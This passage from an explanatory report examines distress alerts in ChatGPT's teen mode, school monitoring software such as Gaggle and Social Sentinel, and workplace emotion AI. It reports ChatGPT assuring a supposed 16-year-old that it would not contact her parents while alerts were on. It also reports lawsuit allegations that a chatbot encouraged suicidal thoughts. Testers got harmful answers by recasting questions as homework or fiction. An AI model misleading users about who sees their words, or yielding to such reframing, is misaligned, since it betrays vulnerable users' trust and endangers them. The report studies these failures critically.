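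The Youth AI Safety Institute stood by its findings and replied that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours, but it didn't say how many. The lack of alerts would be strong evidence against the feature if there were ten such accounts, but weak evidence if there were only two. ABC News also noted that Common Sense Media takes money from OpenAI, though the group still gave ChatGPT the worst rating on its scale.

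The Youth AI Safety Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is, but its evidence allows other explanations. The accounts with alerts had weeks of sensitive conversations, but they had also been linked for much longer than the accounts without alerts. At least the later account with alerts was also paid, while those without alerts were free.

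A second test, by the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a research and advocacy group, avoided the linking problem. Brinsa describes the set-up in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*. In October 2026, researchers created four accounts for 13-year-olds, one each in the United States, Canada, Britain and Ireland. They linked each account to a parent's and waited at least a day. Then, from each account, they asked the same 30 questions about eating disorders, substance abuse, and suicide and self-harm, starting a new conversation every time.

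The British and Irish parents got an alert within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parents got no alert, though the researchers kept checking for at least five more days. None of the four parents got an alert about eating disorders.

News reports focused on the answers. The researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful. They then spent up to 20 more minutes on each of the others, often presenting the question as homework or fiction, which brought the total to 98, or 82%. These figures measure how well the safeguards resist a persistent user, not alert rates. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and argued that researchers don't apply the method consistently across AI products.

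Two of the four parents got an alert, but the center's own summary was harsher. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), the center said that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases. The center must have been counting conversations or answers, not parents. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026), whose headline comes from the same test, reports more neutrally that alerts varied across four countries.

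The center's results weaken the theory that an account needs weeks of sensitive history before it triggers an alert, because two new accounts produced one almost at once. The results fit OpenAI's point about linking, but linking can't explain why the accounts in the United States and Canada produced no alert. With only one account per country, nobody can tell whether the country made the difference. Two alerts from four accounts are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 93%.

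Together, the tests show that a linked parent can't count on getting an alert after an explicit disclosure. They don't measure how often alerts fail or how often parents get false ones. Measuring false alerts would require many accounts with ordinary conversations.

Some teenagers fall outside the alert system. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute registered several accounts as 19-year-olds. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts in which they talked about middle school and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age but never switched to the teen version. OpenAI told Fried that its age prediction relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks, so the test may have been too short, but a 13-year-old in a crisis may need help sooner than that.

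A buyer who wants better numbers can repeat these tests with a few changes.

- Link every account at least a day before the first message, and record when each alert arrives.
- Use one account per scripted conversation. If 27 of 30 accounts produce an alert, the true rate is probably between 73% and 98%.
- Vary one thing at a time, such as the account's history, the country, the language or the price plan.
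- Include harmless conversations about sad novels, exam stress and news of a death. Showing that specificity is at least 99.9% would take about 3,000 of them without a single false flag, so this figure will usually have to come from the operator.
- Arrange the test with the operator. OpenAI paused the center's Irish account partway through.

### Whether people stop confiding

Accuracy tests cover only what people write. Suppose a fifth of the 1,500 people at risk in the worked case learn about the alerts and decide to say nothing. The detector flags 90% of the remaining 1,200, or 1,080 people. Its measured sensitivity is still 90%, but 420 people at risk now go unflagged instead of 150.

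A randomised trial suggests that promises of confidentiality affect what teenagers are willing to tell a doctor. In *Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances on Adolescents' Willingness to Disclose Information*, Ford and colleagues (1997) played 562 Californian high school students a recording of a visit to a doctor. The doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or didn't mention it. With either promise, 46.5% of the students said they would disclose sensitive information about sexuality, substance use and mental health, compared with 39% without one. The share willing to seek care in future rose from 53% to 67%.

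In the trial, 72% of students said they would return to the doctor who promised complete confidentiality, and 62% to the one who mentioned exceptions. An honest notice about alerts resembles the promise with exceptions. The trial therefore gives some reason to expect that alerts put people off, but that explaining them puts off fewer people than not mentioning them. However, it measured only what students intended to do after hearing a recording, and they were imagining a doctor, not an AI assistant.

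Evidence on online self-censorship comes from real behaviour, but in a setting less like that of AI assistants. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the June 2013 revelations about American government surveillance. The study was observational, so other events may have contributed. A teenager who fears her parents, and may have no one else to tell, may also behave differently from readers who avoid an article because they fear the government.

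Neither study involved a chatbot, and both 2026 assessments used testers playing roles, so they couldn't show whether real teenagers hold back. But the Youth AI Safety Institute documented one exchange that bears on trust, in which ChatGPT told a supposed 16-year-old using a linked account with parental notifications switched on that it wouldn't contact her parents. Tech Times UK reported that Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media described the same pattern.

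This reassurance may keep a teenager talking for an evening. If her father then gets an alert, she learns that the assistant misled her about what she asked, and she has little reason to believe it next time. A buyer should test for this by asking the assistant, in several ways, who might find out about the conversation. Any answer that doesn't match where the data actually goes is a defect, even if the alerts work.

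An operator could measure the effect on disclosure without hiding the alerts from anyone. It could randomly assign new users to different accurate wordings of the notice and compare how many later mention distress, unlink their accounts or leave. However, the operator couldn't distinguish a teenager who moved to an unmonitored chatbot from one who felt better.

### The case for alerts

Bereaved families argue that failing to intervene does more harm. Maria Raine's 16-year-old son told ChatGPT that only it knew of his suicide attempts, and it thanked him for his trust, according to her family's lawsuit. In eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*, she objects that the chatbot took no action even though her son had made clear that he was suicidal and had a plan. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026) reports that a Canadian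 mother has sued over the death of her 24-year-old daughter, claiming that the chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts and that its maker failed to intervene over 18 months.

These are allegations in lawsuits, and neither case shows that an alert would have saved a life. But they partly answer the worry about trust. If someone confides only in a chatbot, keeping that confidence doesn't bring anyone else to help. In the worked case, alerts that silenced 300 people might still be worth it if they brought effective help to most of the 1,080 people the detector flagged.

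The Youth AI Safety Institute, whose advisers include practising child psychiatrists, also argues that faster alerts are possible. In its tests of mental health apps for teenagers, a similar disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes.

Whether an alert helps depends on who receives it. One of the institute's four invented teenagers lived with an abusive father, and a tester wrote that her father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The assessment counts the missing alert as a failure, but for a real girl with such a father, alerting him could be the most dangerous outcome. The families' argument is strongest when the user has described a plan and the alert goes to someone the user chose or would accept. It is much weaker when the alert is based on a vague inference about mood and goes to whoever is linked to the account.

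### How both errors create pressure to collect more

An operator can justify collecting more data whichever way the detector fails. The natural response to a missed case is to examine older conversations, more kinds of signal and more users, while a false alarm is a reason to gather more context so that the software can distinguish a novelist from someone in danger.

Measuring the errors also takes data. To find out how many flags were right, someone has to follow what happened to the people flagged. To find missed cases, someone has to read conversations the software did not flag. In the worked case, about one in every 6,600 unflagged users is a missed case, so reviewers picking users at random would have to check about 66,000 to find ten. Hanson describes a general conflict between detecting risk, which requires operators to analyse conversations heavily and keep sensitive health data,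 and privacy principles, under which they should keep as little as possible. Removing identifying details can strip out context that a model learns from, but leaving them in makes it easier to work out who wrote the text.

The Youth AI Safety Institute makes both demands in one assessment. It wants alerts to include the time and more detail about the conversation, and it wants some form of notification or support for teenagers without a linked parent. It also objects that ChatGPT deleted a disclosure from its memory when the tester asked, and wants OpenAI to treat requests to delete such disclosures as relevant to safety. Elsewhere it rates ChatGPT "high risk" for its use of data, partly because OpenAI trains its models on teenagers' conversations by default.

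Each request is reasonable, and some need very little data. A timestamp would help a parent without revealing what the teenager wrote. But keeping a disclosure after a user asks to have it deleted takes away her control over the most sensitive thing she has said, and someone could later use the record for another purpose. An operator that does this should say how long it keeps the record and who can read it.

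Asking the user a question can often reduce errors less intrusively than searching her history. Before the teen version launched, nearly all of ChatGPT's replies to the prompts that warranted a crisis resource included a question, usually about whether the user was safe at that moment. Afterwards, only 13% did. When asked, a novelist can explain that she is writing a novel, and someone in danger can say so before anyone else reads the conversation.

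## Checking a feature before a school uses it

American school districts were running distress detection on students' accounts long before chatbots had it. Owasso Public Schools in Oklahoma, for example, has used it since 2016. These districts' records are some of the best evidence of what an institution does with flags.

### What the products scan and who gets the alerts

Gaggle, GoGuardian, Lightspeed and Securly all sell monitoring software to schools. Gaggle covers about 6 million students in roughly 1,500 districts. The Associated Press and the Seattle Times investigated Gaggle in 2025, and The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, published the results.

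Gaggle's software scans what students write or search for on a school laptop or tablet, 24 hours a day. It also scans their own devices whenever they log into a school account. If it finds a possible sign of suicide, self-harm, bullying or violence, it sends a screenshot to Gaggle's reviewers. If they think it might be serious, Gaggle alerts the school, and if the danger seems imminent, it phones school officials. At night, the call goes to whoever the school listed as an emergency contact. In rare cases when nobody answers, Gaggle may ask the police to check on the student.

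GoGuardian's Beacon can also lead to a phone call. Route Fifty's *Computer programs monitor students' every word in the name of safety* (2024) describes a call to an elementary school counsellor about a child who had searched "how to die". The child wanted information and was in no danger.

Some products record text that nobody sent. A Florida student told the Associated Press that two students at her school once typed something threatening about a teacher and then deleted it. Lightspeed detected the text, and she said someone took the two students away about five minutes later. She had heard the story while interviewing the teacher for the school newspaper (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*).

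For *Hand in Hand* (2025), the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology surveyed American students, teachers and parents between June and August of that year. 89% of teachers said their school monitored students' online activity, but only 50% of parents knew that their child's school did. Among teachers at schools with monitoring, 39% said it continued outside school hours and 29% said it covered students' personal devices.

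The newest products scan conversations with AI. According to Bloomberg Law's *Monitoring Students' AI Chats Is a Booming Business* (2025), companies warned schools that chatbots could lead students to self-harm, then offered software to monitor the chats. Lightspeed Systems says in *Governing AI in Schools* that 42% of students use chatbots for emotional support and that 40% of high-risk online activity happens after school hours.

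Securly has published the most data. *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology* (Klein, 2026) reports that the company analysed nearly 1.2 million interactions between students and AI in more than 1,300 districts, from December 2025 to February 2026. It marked 2% of them as possible signs of violence, cyberbullying or self-harm, compared with 0.4% of ordinary internet searches. The 2% amounts to more than 24,000 interactions, or between one and two per district per week. Students may confide more in a chatbot than in a search engine, but Securly's chief executive also pointed out that the company has had years to refine its detection for searches, while its work on AI chats is new, so some of the difference could be false alarms.

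A district that buys Securly's software to find students in distress also gets a tool for enforcing homework rules and finding students who cheat. About a fifth of the interactions broke the district's policies or raised safety concerns, and 95% of the queries the software deflected were attempts to get AI to do schoolwork.

Securly's *1.2 Million Student AI Conversations in 80 Days* states that the data behind the analysis contained nothing that identified a student, but students are not anonymous to their schools. When one student asked a chatbot to help write an email telling their mother about suicidal thoughts, Securly "unmasked" the student and district officials learned of the case. This was probably the right decision, but families should know that someone can decide to identify a student.

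### Social Sentinel

Colleges provide the clearest documented case of a welfare product being used for another purpose. Social Sentinel, which cost a few thousand dollars a year, scanned social media posts to find students who might harm themselves or others. Reporters from the Dallas Morning News and UC Berkeley's journalism school obtained more than 56,000 pages of records about the service. Pulitzer Center's *Tracked* (2022) reports their findings that at least 37 colleges had used it since 2015 and that some campus police forces had used it to watch protests.

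In 2017, a police analyst at Kennesaw State University in Georgia prepared for a senator's town hall meeting by entering information about demonstrators and protest groups into Social Sentinel. The police then tracked the demonstrators' online activity for days. In a briefing about the event, they also named Marisa Pyle, a 19-year-old activist who studied at a different college and did not know she was being watched. The department used the tool to monitor at least two other protests, and the analyst's job description from that year included checking it for "crime, civil unrest, protests".

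The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill paid $24,500 a year for Social Sentinel and used it to follow protests against a Confederate statue in 2018. The records the university gave the reporters showed no other use of it.

A third case is disputed. At North Carolina A&T, a Social Sentinel employee suggested adding keywords about a cheerleader's complaint that the school had mishandled her rape allegation. The university's social media manager replied, "Yes, please add these in." The university denies monitoring protests and says the employee's email was an attempt to sell it an extra product, but the reporters found no evidence that the feature cost extra.

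That feature, the Local+ List, let a college add its own search terms to the ones the company had chosen. In 2015, a company employee also told the police chief at North Carolina State University that he could upload a list of Twitter users to follow. The university says it didn't target individuals or groups.

The chief executive of Navigate360, which bought Social Sentinel in 2020, said that "the word protest is not even in our engines". Even if that was always true of the built-in detector, a college could still have typed in the word. A buyer should therefore ask what the product detects by default and what terms customers can add.

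It is less clear that this was function creep in the sense of a gradual change. Gary Margolis, who co-founded the company, said publicly that it was not OK to target and surveil individuals or groups. Meanwhile, its representatives were telling colleges that the service could help with "forestalling" protests, and a company white paper said alerts could reveal "leaders or agitators" in a crowd. Margolis traced the idea for the company to a briefing he heard as a campus police chief, which covered thefts, a sexual assault and a planned protest. The company seems to have offered the service for two purposes from early on and told the public about only one. For students who knew only that purpose, the effect was the same as function creep, because the service had a new target and, in Pyle's case, the police were watching a new person. The alerts didn't have to go to anyone new, because the campus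 police already ran the tool.

Rules on using Social Sentinel might have helped, but colleges had hardly any. In 2015 the company behind it suggested that the University of North Texas adopt a policy banning the monitoring of protests unless they threatened public safety. The reporters found no signed copy of the policy, and none of the colleges that responded to them had rules specifically for Social Sentinel.

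In Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023), the reporters say they also found no evidence that an alert had saved a student's life. Some school officials put the false positive rate, presumably the share of alerts that were wrong, close to 99%. Navigate360 called much of the investigation inaccurate, speculative and outdated. The records are mostly from 2015 to 2019, but their age doesn't change what the Kennesaw emails show. UNC ended its contract after the first story.

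### Discipline and the police

In August 2023, friends of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she answered with a joke about killing Mexicans. She was using a chat tool linked to her school email, and Gaggle flagged the message. Police arrested her that morning. According to her family's lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and her parents couldn't speak to her until the next day. Lurye reports that a court then put her under house arrest for eight weeks, had a psychologist evaluate her and sent her to an alternative school for 20 days.

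Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said that the school hadn't used the product as intended and that he wished it had been "a teachable moment". But a law Tennessee had passed that year required people to report any threat of mass violence against a school to the police immediately, regardless of how a vendor intended its product to be used.

*Public Schools' Eye of Sauron* (Dunn, 2026) describes a high school student in Arizona's Marana district who was at home drafting an email to a teacher about a bad grade. He typed a joke about shooting up the school, read it aloud to his mother and deleted it. The principal phoned her within the hour. She explained that it was a joke, and he had never been in trouble before, but the school suspended him. His family sued, and the case is in a state trial court. Dunn thinks the student has a strong case because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that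 schools have very limited power to punish what students say off campus.

The Marana district had told students that it scanned their email and might discipline them for "objectionable" messages, so punishment was not a new consequence there. But a student who read that warning could reasonably have thought that only sent messages counted.

Alerts can also lead to compulsory treatment. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, and 72 involuntary hospitalisation cases followed, about one for every seven alerts. Some of these may have saved lives, but the total alone doesn't show how many of the 72 were in danger, and the district didn't comment. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told the Associated Press that many children remember involuntary examinations as traumatic.

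In 2025, the Center for Democracy & Technology asked students and teachers whether monitoring had led to trouble at school or contact with the police. It describes both as common, though no more so than a year earlier. A small share of respondents also reported contact from immigration enforcement. These answers don't show what share of students were affected, because respondents could report something that had happened to anyone at their school, and many could report the same incident.

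The harm falls more heavily on some students. In an earlier survey covered by Education Week (2023), special education teachers and teachers in schools with federal funding for low-income students were more likely to know of a student whom the police had contacted because of a flag. Center for Democracy & Technology (2022) found that 39% of LGBTQ+ students were comfortable with the police taking part in monitoring, compared with 54% of other students. A false alarm can still lead to detention, because schools sometimes punish students for how they react to being confronted, even when they don't punish what the software flagged. LAist cites Elizabeth Laird, a director at the center, on these punishments.

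### Disclosure and false alarms

Reporters investigating Gaggle in Vancouver, Washington, asked the school district for records about what the software flagged. The district accidentally gave them links to almost 3,500 student documents that still had names in them. Anyone with a link could open the files without a password. The documents included poems, college essays and role-play with AI chatbots, and students had written in them about depression, addiction and eating disorders.

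Gaggle later changed its system so that screenshot links require a Gaggle login after 72 hours. It says the links must stay open until then so that emergency contacts, who often get alerts on their phones late at night, can respond quickly. Round-the-clock alerts therefore made the records less secure.

In at least six of the Vancouver screenshots, students had written about being gay or transgender or struggling with their gender, so the alerts may have outed them to school officials. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that a self-harm alert had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. A Durham teacher who didn't know the school was testing Gaggle had promised confidentiality for an assignment on mental health, and the software then alerted officials to something a student had disclosed. The board voted in 2023 to stop using Gaggle.

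Those alerts may have been correct about the risk of self-harm. But even an accurate alert can harm a student by revealing their sexuality, because the same sentence may reveal both.

False alarms are common even after Gaggle's staff review the flags. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, or about 28 a week. Lurye reports that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 caused by homework. Officials thought the other ten or so a week mattered. One student told the Associated Press that Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

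Creative students seem to set off the software more often. Over a year, it sent alerts about roughly 10% of students in the Vancouver district, but about 25% of those at its arts school. One of the arts school students, Bryn Foster, had to go to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene.

Monitoring can also stop students from looking for help. When Zoe Reiland, a student in Owasso, learned about Gaggle, she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. A Vancouver counsellor said students find a workaround once they know the software is flagging them. Students could lose trust in AI assistants in the same way.

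### The lawsuit in Lawrence

The Lawrence school district bought Gaggle's scanning software for more than $162,000 to support students' mental health and help with "crisis management", according to EdSurge's *What Do We Know About the Edtech Services That Watch Students?* (2025). Student journalists objected that the software could expose their confidential reporting. Administrators agreed in April 2024 to exempt them, but the students allege that the district never did. Nine current and former students sued in August 2025, arguing that the scanning violated their rights to free speech and a free press and amounted to illegal searches.

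The Gaggle contract had ended that summer. In October the district asked the judge to dismiss much of the case, partly because it no longer used Gaggle. Smith's *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* reports that the district didn't tell the court it had moved to ManagedMethods, which does the same kind of monitoring. The district later admitted that it hadn't told the public about the switch, and the school board never voted on it.

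Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district acknowledges quiet switch from Gaggle in court documents* reports the district's argument that students can't expect privacy on school-owned platforms, and that the software only flagged files and temporarily quarantined them. The district also argues that the Children's Internet Protection Act permitted the monitoring and perhaps required it. Lightspeed makes a similar claim about the act. The act requires schools that receive certain federal funds to adopt a policy of monitoring minors online, but Congress added that nothing in it requires them to track the internet use of an identifiable minor.

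Another part of the defence is that students could have used the district's Microsoft accounts, which neither product monitored. This may help answer the free speech claim, but it weakens the defence's other arguments. If the law or students' safety required this kind of scanning, it is hard to see why the district left equivalent accounts unscanned.

The students have won their dispute over records about the change of vendor. In April 2026 the judge, Kathryn Vratil, found that the district had broken the state's open records law by not responding properly to their request. *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law* (Lawrence Journal-World, 2026) reports that she also dismissed the claims against the board and two administrators, and ruled that students who had graduated could no longer ask for an order against the monitoring. In June she found that the district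 hadn't acted in good faith, and called its response "drawn out, hollow and perplexing". *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that the district must pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees.

A jury trial is due to start on 4 January 2027. The court has not yet decided whether the scanning itself was lawful.

### The case for monitoring

School staff report that alerts help. Susan Enfield, then superintendent of a district near Seattle, described a middle school student who may have been a victim of trafficking. The student knew that a staff member read whatever Gaggle flagged, and used Gaggle to ask for help. School officials in Lawrence say the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. The counsellor who got the call about the child's search for "how to die" still values GoGuardian, because other calls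 let her intervene. A counsellor in Vancouver said even less serious alerts give her a reason to meet students she doesn't know.

Patterson also argues that a school will be held liable if a student makes a threat on its computers, so students can't expect free expression there. Many parents have mixed feelings. Bryn Foster's mother was upset that the district had released students' records, but she also wanted to avoid a school shooting or a suicide.

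These accounts are credible, but they don't show how often monitoring helps or what would have happened without it. In 2023, the research organisation RAND found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks, and concluded that no research had comprehensively examined how these programs affect suicide prevention. The Federation of American Scientists notes that RAND's researchers also raised concerns about privacy, bias, the difficulty of opting out and escalation to the police. Two years later, the Associated Press and the Seattle Times still found no independent research showing that monitoring measurably lowers suicide rates or reduces violence.

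RAND's finding doesn't mean that the software fails. Suicide is too rare for a single district to measure the software's effect on deaths. A district could count how many alerts led to help for a student whom staff weren't already worried about, but officials told the reporters that they don't track how well the technology works.

Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author of the RAND report, pointed out that more alerts won't prevent suicides if a school has too few counsellors. Vancouver's three-year contract cost $328,036, about the cost of one extra counsellor. In Owasso, Gaggle sent close to 1,000 alerts in the 2023–24 school year, including 168 for harassment. Federal investigators later found that the district had responded with "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment. Better detection wouldn't have solved that problem, because families had already reported it.

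### Questions to settle before switching it on

A school should have written answers to these questions before the software scans its first message.

- Who can change what the software looks for? Kennesaw State's police could enter the names of protest groups themselves. The school should have the vendor disable custom keywords and lists of people, or make someone outside the discipline office approve every addition.
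- Can a flag lead to punishment? Marana suspended a student over a deleted joke. If the school buys the product for welfare, its code of conduct should rule out discipline based on a flag alone, and should separate any homework checks from distress alerts.
- What must staff report once they have seen it? In Tennessee, state law narrowed the school's choices before anyone had considered whether the girl was joking. A lawyer should answer this before the purchase.
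- Who responds at night? If nobody picks up, Gaggle may call the police. The school needs trained staff on call, or it should switch off the scanning after hours and tell families that nobody is watching then.
- Does the software capture drafts, deleted text or personal devices? Someone should type a harmless test phrase, delete it and see whether an alert arrives.
- What will parents hear, and from whom? Unless the danger is immediate, a counsellor should talk to the student first and leave out anything about sexuality or gender that the parents don't need to know. This could have prevented the outing in Durham.
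- What can teachers promise? The Durham teacher offered confidentiality that the school had already made impossible. Teachers, students and parents all need to know about the monitoring before it starts, including during a pilot.
- Do the exemptions work? The Lawrence journalists say theirs never did. The school can check by sending test messages from an exempt account.
- Who can open an alert? Someone should try the link on a device that isn't logged in, which would have exposed the problem in Vancouver.
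- What result would make the school stop? Staff should record whether each alert was a false alarm, concerned a student they were already helping, or led to new help. The school should decide in advance how many cases of new help would justify spending the money on software instead of a counsellor.
- Who has to approve a new vendor or a new feature? Lawrence replaced Gaggle without a public vote. A change of product, or an extension to students' AI chats, should go back to the board with these questions answered again.

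## Checking a feature before an employer uses it

Employers buy welfare features for some of the same reasons schools do, but a flag can cost an employee their income. At the invented university, the feature flagged Dana's tutor after the tutor wrote about exhaustion. If the alert goes to an occupational health nurse, the tutor may get a lighter timetable, but if it goes to the head of department, it may affect whether the university renews the tutor's contract.

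### What the tools collect and what managers see

Tools that try to predict mental health problems collect data in two ways, according to TechRadar's *'It bothers me that this could be deployed by employers'*. Employees supply some of it themselves, in mood check-ins, sleep logs, journal entries and conversations with a chatbot. The rest comes from passive sensing, in which background software records how much people move, how often they message others, how they speak and how quickly they type.

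*Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023) describes analytics programs that some employers use to infer employees' wellbeing and emotions without their noticing. These programs combine data from messages, wearable sensors, eye trackers, social media and location tracking. Some systems show the results to supervisors and department heads. Others, such as security programs that look for employees who might harm the company, restrict access to the results more tightly.

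The table lists common arrangements. Customers can often change them, so a buyer should check each one against the contract and the actual settings.

| Tool | What it collects | What a manager usually gets |
|---|---|---|
| Wellness app | Health questionnaires, steps, heart rate, sometimes blood test results | Group totals, though someone must keep individual records if rewards or penalties depend on them |
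| Mood survey | Ratings and written comments | Team averages, sometimes with the comments in full |
| Sentiment analysis | Emails, chat messages or calls | Team trends or a score for each person, depending on the product |
| Fatigue camera | Images of a driver's eyes and face | Alerts about individual drivers, often with video |
| Emotional-support chatbot | Whatever the employee types | Figures on how many people use it, while the vendor keeps the conversations |
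| General AI assistant | Questions, files and answers | No wellbeing report, but the company's administrators can often search or export the logs |

Group figures are safer than individual ones, although an average for a small team can reveal one person's answer. An employer can work out how much individual data a tool needs. A fatigue system has to identify the driver who is falling asleep, but a survey can show that the night shift is miserable without naming anyone. If the vendor offers names anyway, the employer should have to explain what it would do with them.

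Employers can easily overlook the general assistant because nobody bought it as a welfare feature. Suppose an employee asks it how to cope with panic attacks before meetings. The company may later search the logs during a lawsuit or security investigation and find her question, even if no distress detector flagged it. Before launch, someone should type a distinctive sentence into the assistant and ask an administrator to try to find it in the logs.

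### What workers hope for and fear

Nazanin Andalibi, a researcher at the University of Michigan, and Karen Boyd analysed patent applications for using emotion AI at work. This software infers how people feel from their faces, voices, writing or bodily signals. In a University of Michigan School of Information article, Andalibi explains that applicants promised to support employees' wellbeing and keep workplaces safe, but also to help employers decide whom to promote or fire. Employers could therefore use these inventions for either purpose without departing from what the applicants originally claimed.

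*Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, 2023) analysed survey answers from 395 American adults to find out what people would think of being observed by emotion AI at work. Of these, 289 came from a sample that matched the population by age, sex and ethnicity. The other 106 were people of colour, transgender or non-binary people, or people with experience of mental illness, whose views might be outweighed in a representative sample.

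Participants rated 28 short scenarios in which an employer's software inferred their emotional state from their words, voice or face. Each scenario gave a purpose, such as diagnosing mental illness earlier. Participants then described in their own words the benefits and risks they saw.

About 31% of participants thought their employer might become more aware of health problems and offer more support, and 16% mentioned earlier detection of illness. Smaller groups hoped the software would prevent violence or self-harm, or alert a manager when they had too much work. But 32% saw no benefit to themselves. Just over half feared losing their privacy, and a third feared employers would use the results to fire them unfairly or deny them benefits or promotions. One participant wrote that knowing about the analysis "would ironically have a negative effect on my mental health".

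The scenarios mentioned benefits but no risks, so they probably didn't prompt these fears. The percentages count only people who raised a point unprompted, and more may have agreed with it. However, most participants were imagining the software, and Corvite and colleagues don't present them as representative of all workers.

Corvite and colleagues argue that some harms would remain even if emotion AI were accurate and unbiased, and this seems right. An employee who is hiding depression to protect a promotion has more to fear from a correct inference than from a random one. Some of the benefits don't require an employer to see anything. One participant hoped that software would notice a relapse of obsessive-compulsive disorder early enough for them to act on it, which would only require showing the result to the employee.

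### What happened to workers under emotion AI

Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi interviewed 15 American workers for about 90 minutes each between June and October 2021. Six of them knew that their employers used emotion AI. The other nine imagined it as an addition to the monitoring they already had.

A customer service worker described software that listened to her calls and prompted her to smile more if she didn't sound cheerful enough. A teacher said that her employer analysed her face and voice during remote lessons to help measure her performance. The employer coached teachers who expressed themselves the wrong way and warned them that they might not be rehired. She learned to control her face and lower her voice so that the software wouldn't detect stress. If other teachers did the same, the employer's measurements partly reflected how well teachers could control their faces and voices.

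Another customer service worker described a colleague's performance review that used video-based emotion tracking and other data to estimate how satisfied and engaged the colleague was. The result suggested dissatisfaction, and managers then began to doubt whether the colleague was up to the job. The same result could have prompted someone to ask what was wrong at work.

A healthcare aide told the researchers about a pregnant colleague who hadn't yet told her employer. After the software inferred that she was feeling negative emotions, the employer raised this with her and said she wasn't warm enough towards patients. She felt forced to reveal the pregnancy to explain herself. The employer eventually told her to improve or quit, and she left. Alerts about other matters may have outed students in a similar way.

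These accounts are plausible, but the last two are second-hand, and the interviews took place before employers had today's AI assistants. The performance review also doesn't meet the standard for documented reuse, because the worker's account doesn't include the employer's original stated purpose for the tracking. With 15 participants, the study is too small to show how common such treatment is.

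### Go365 in West Virginia

In 2018 a wellness app became one of the grievances behind a statewide teachers' strike in West Virginia. The state's Public Employees Insurance Agency (PEIA), which insures teachers, had adopted Go365, an app from the health insurer Humana. PEIA planned to charge people who didn't earn enough points, not to make the app compulsory as people often say, and it dropped at least part of that plan before the strike began.

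PEIA's *Benefit Coordinator Quarterly Workshop* (2018) describes how members could earn the 3,000 points they needed. Submitting their blood pressure, blood glucose, cholesterol and body mass index earned 2,000, and results in a healthy range earned up to 2,000 more. Completing a first health questionnaire earned another 1,000, so someone could reach the target without wearing a fitness tracker. Members who connected a tracker got one point for every 1,000 steps. Points also earned gift cards and other rewards.

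The penalties were due to start in July 2019. Kabler's *Delegates criticize WV PEIA wellness program as ‘invasion of privacy’* reports that members without enough points would pay $25 more a month, and their deductible, the amount they pay for care before insurance contributes, would rise by $500. Refusing could therefore have cost a teacher $800 a year, nearly 2% of the average teacher's salary of $44,700 listed in e-WV, the state's online encyclopedia.

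The governor gave way on 29 January 2018, when *Gov. Justice recommends changes to PEIA's Go365* (West Virginia Governor's Office, 2018) announced that the app would be entirely voluntary, with no penalties. A day later, teachers in *Raleigh County teachers share concerns, say they’re ready to take action* (Register-Herald, 2018) still listed the "invasive" Go365 among their main complaints, alongside insurance premiums, pay and seniority. The strike began on 22 February and lasted nine days. One participant told The Activist History Review (2018) that the app "feels like it should be voluntary, but it is not".

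The app was only part of the dispute. e-WV describes insurance as at least as important to the strike as pay, and rising costs affected everyone, including those who didn't mind sharing their blood pressure. Teachers objected to handing over their health data and to paying if they refused. None of these accounts describes a school using that data against a teacher.

In March, PEIA (2018) announced it was ending the contract. It gave two reasons: the rewards counted as taxable income, which made reporting difficult, and without them the app "would not be worth the investment as a voluntary benefit". The agency evidently didn't expect many people to use Go365 without the rewards.

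PEIA kept an older penalty. Since July 2015, it had added $500 to the deductible of members who didn't complete a yearly health task. The first task was about having a primary care doctor, and the next two were about health measurements. By March 2018, members who wanted to avoid the charge needed results within set ranges, or a doctor's statement that they had a clinical reason for missing them. The agency had said in its slides that its main aim was for members to know their own health status, and had called the programme "slowly progressive". PEIA had gone from penalising members for not having a doctor to penalising them for blood results outside the set ranges, a far larger change than any single year's instructions would suggest.

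### The case for watching for fatigue

Employers have a financial reason to want early warning of mental health problems. Depression and anxiety cost the global economy $1 trillion a year in lost productivity, according to a World Health Organization estimate cited by TechRadar. But their better argument is safety, because a driver who falls asleep can kill people who never agreed to take that risk.

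NRMA's *The best safety systems to prevent driver fatigue* (2025) reports estimates that fatigue plays a part in one in five Australian crashes, and that these crashes are almost three times as likely to be fatal as others. NRMA, a motoring organisation that also sells driver training, summarises research for the Australian Automobile Association. In one randomised trial with fleet drivers, researchers compared driving with and without alarms from two fatigue detectors.

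- Guardian, which uses a camera to recognise closing eyelids, reduced fatigue events by 55%, hard braking by 48% and hard cornering by 34%.
- Optalert reduced critical drowsiness events by more than 50%, with a similar fall in harsh braking. Drivers also chose to nap more often, although nobody had told them to.

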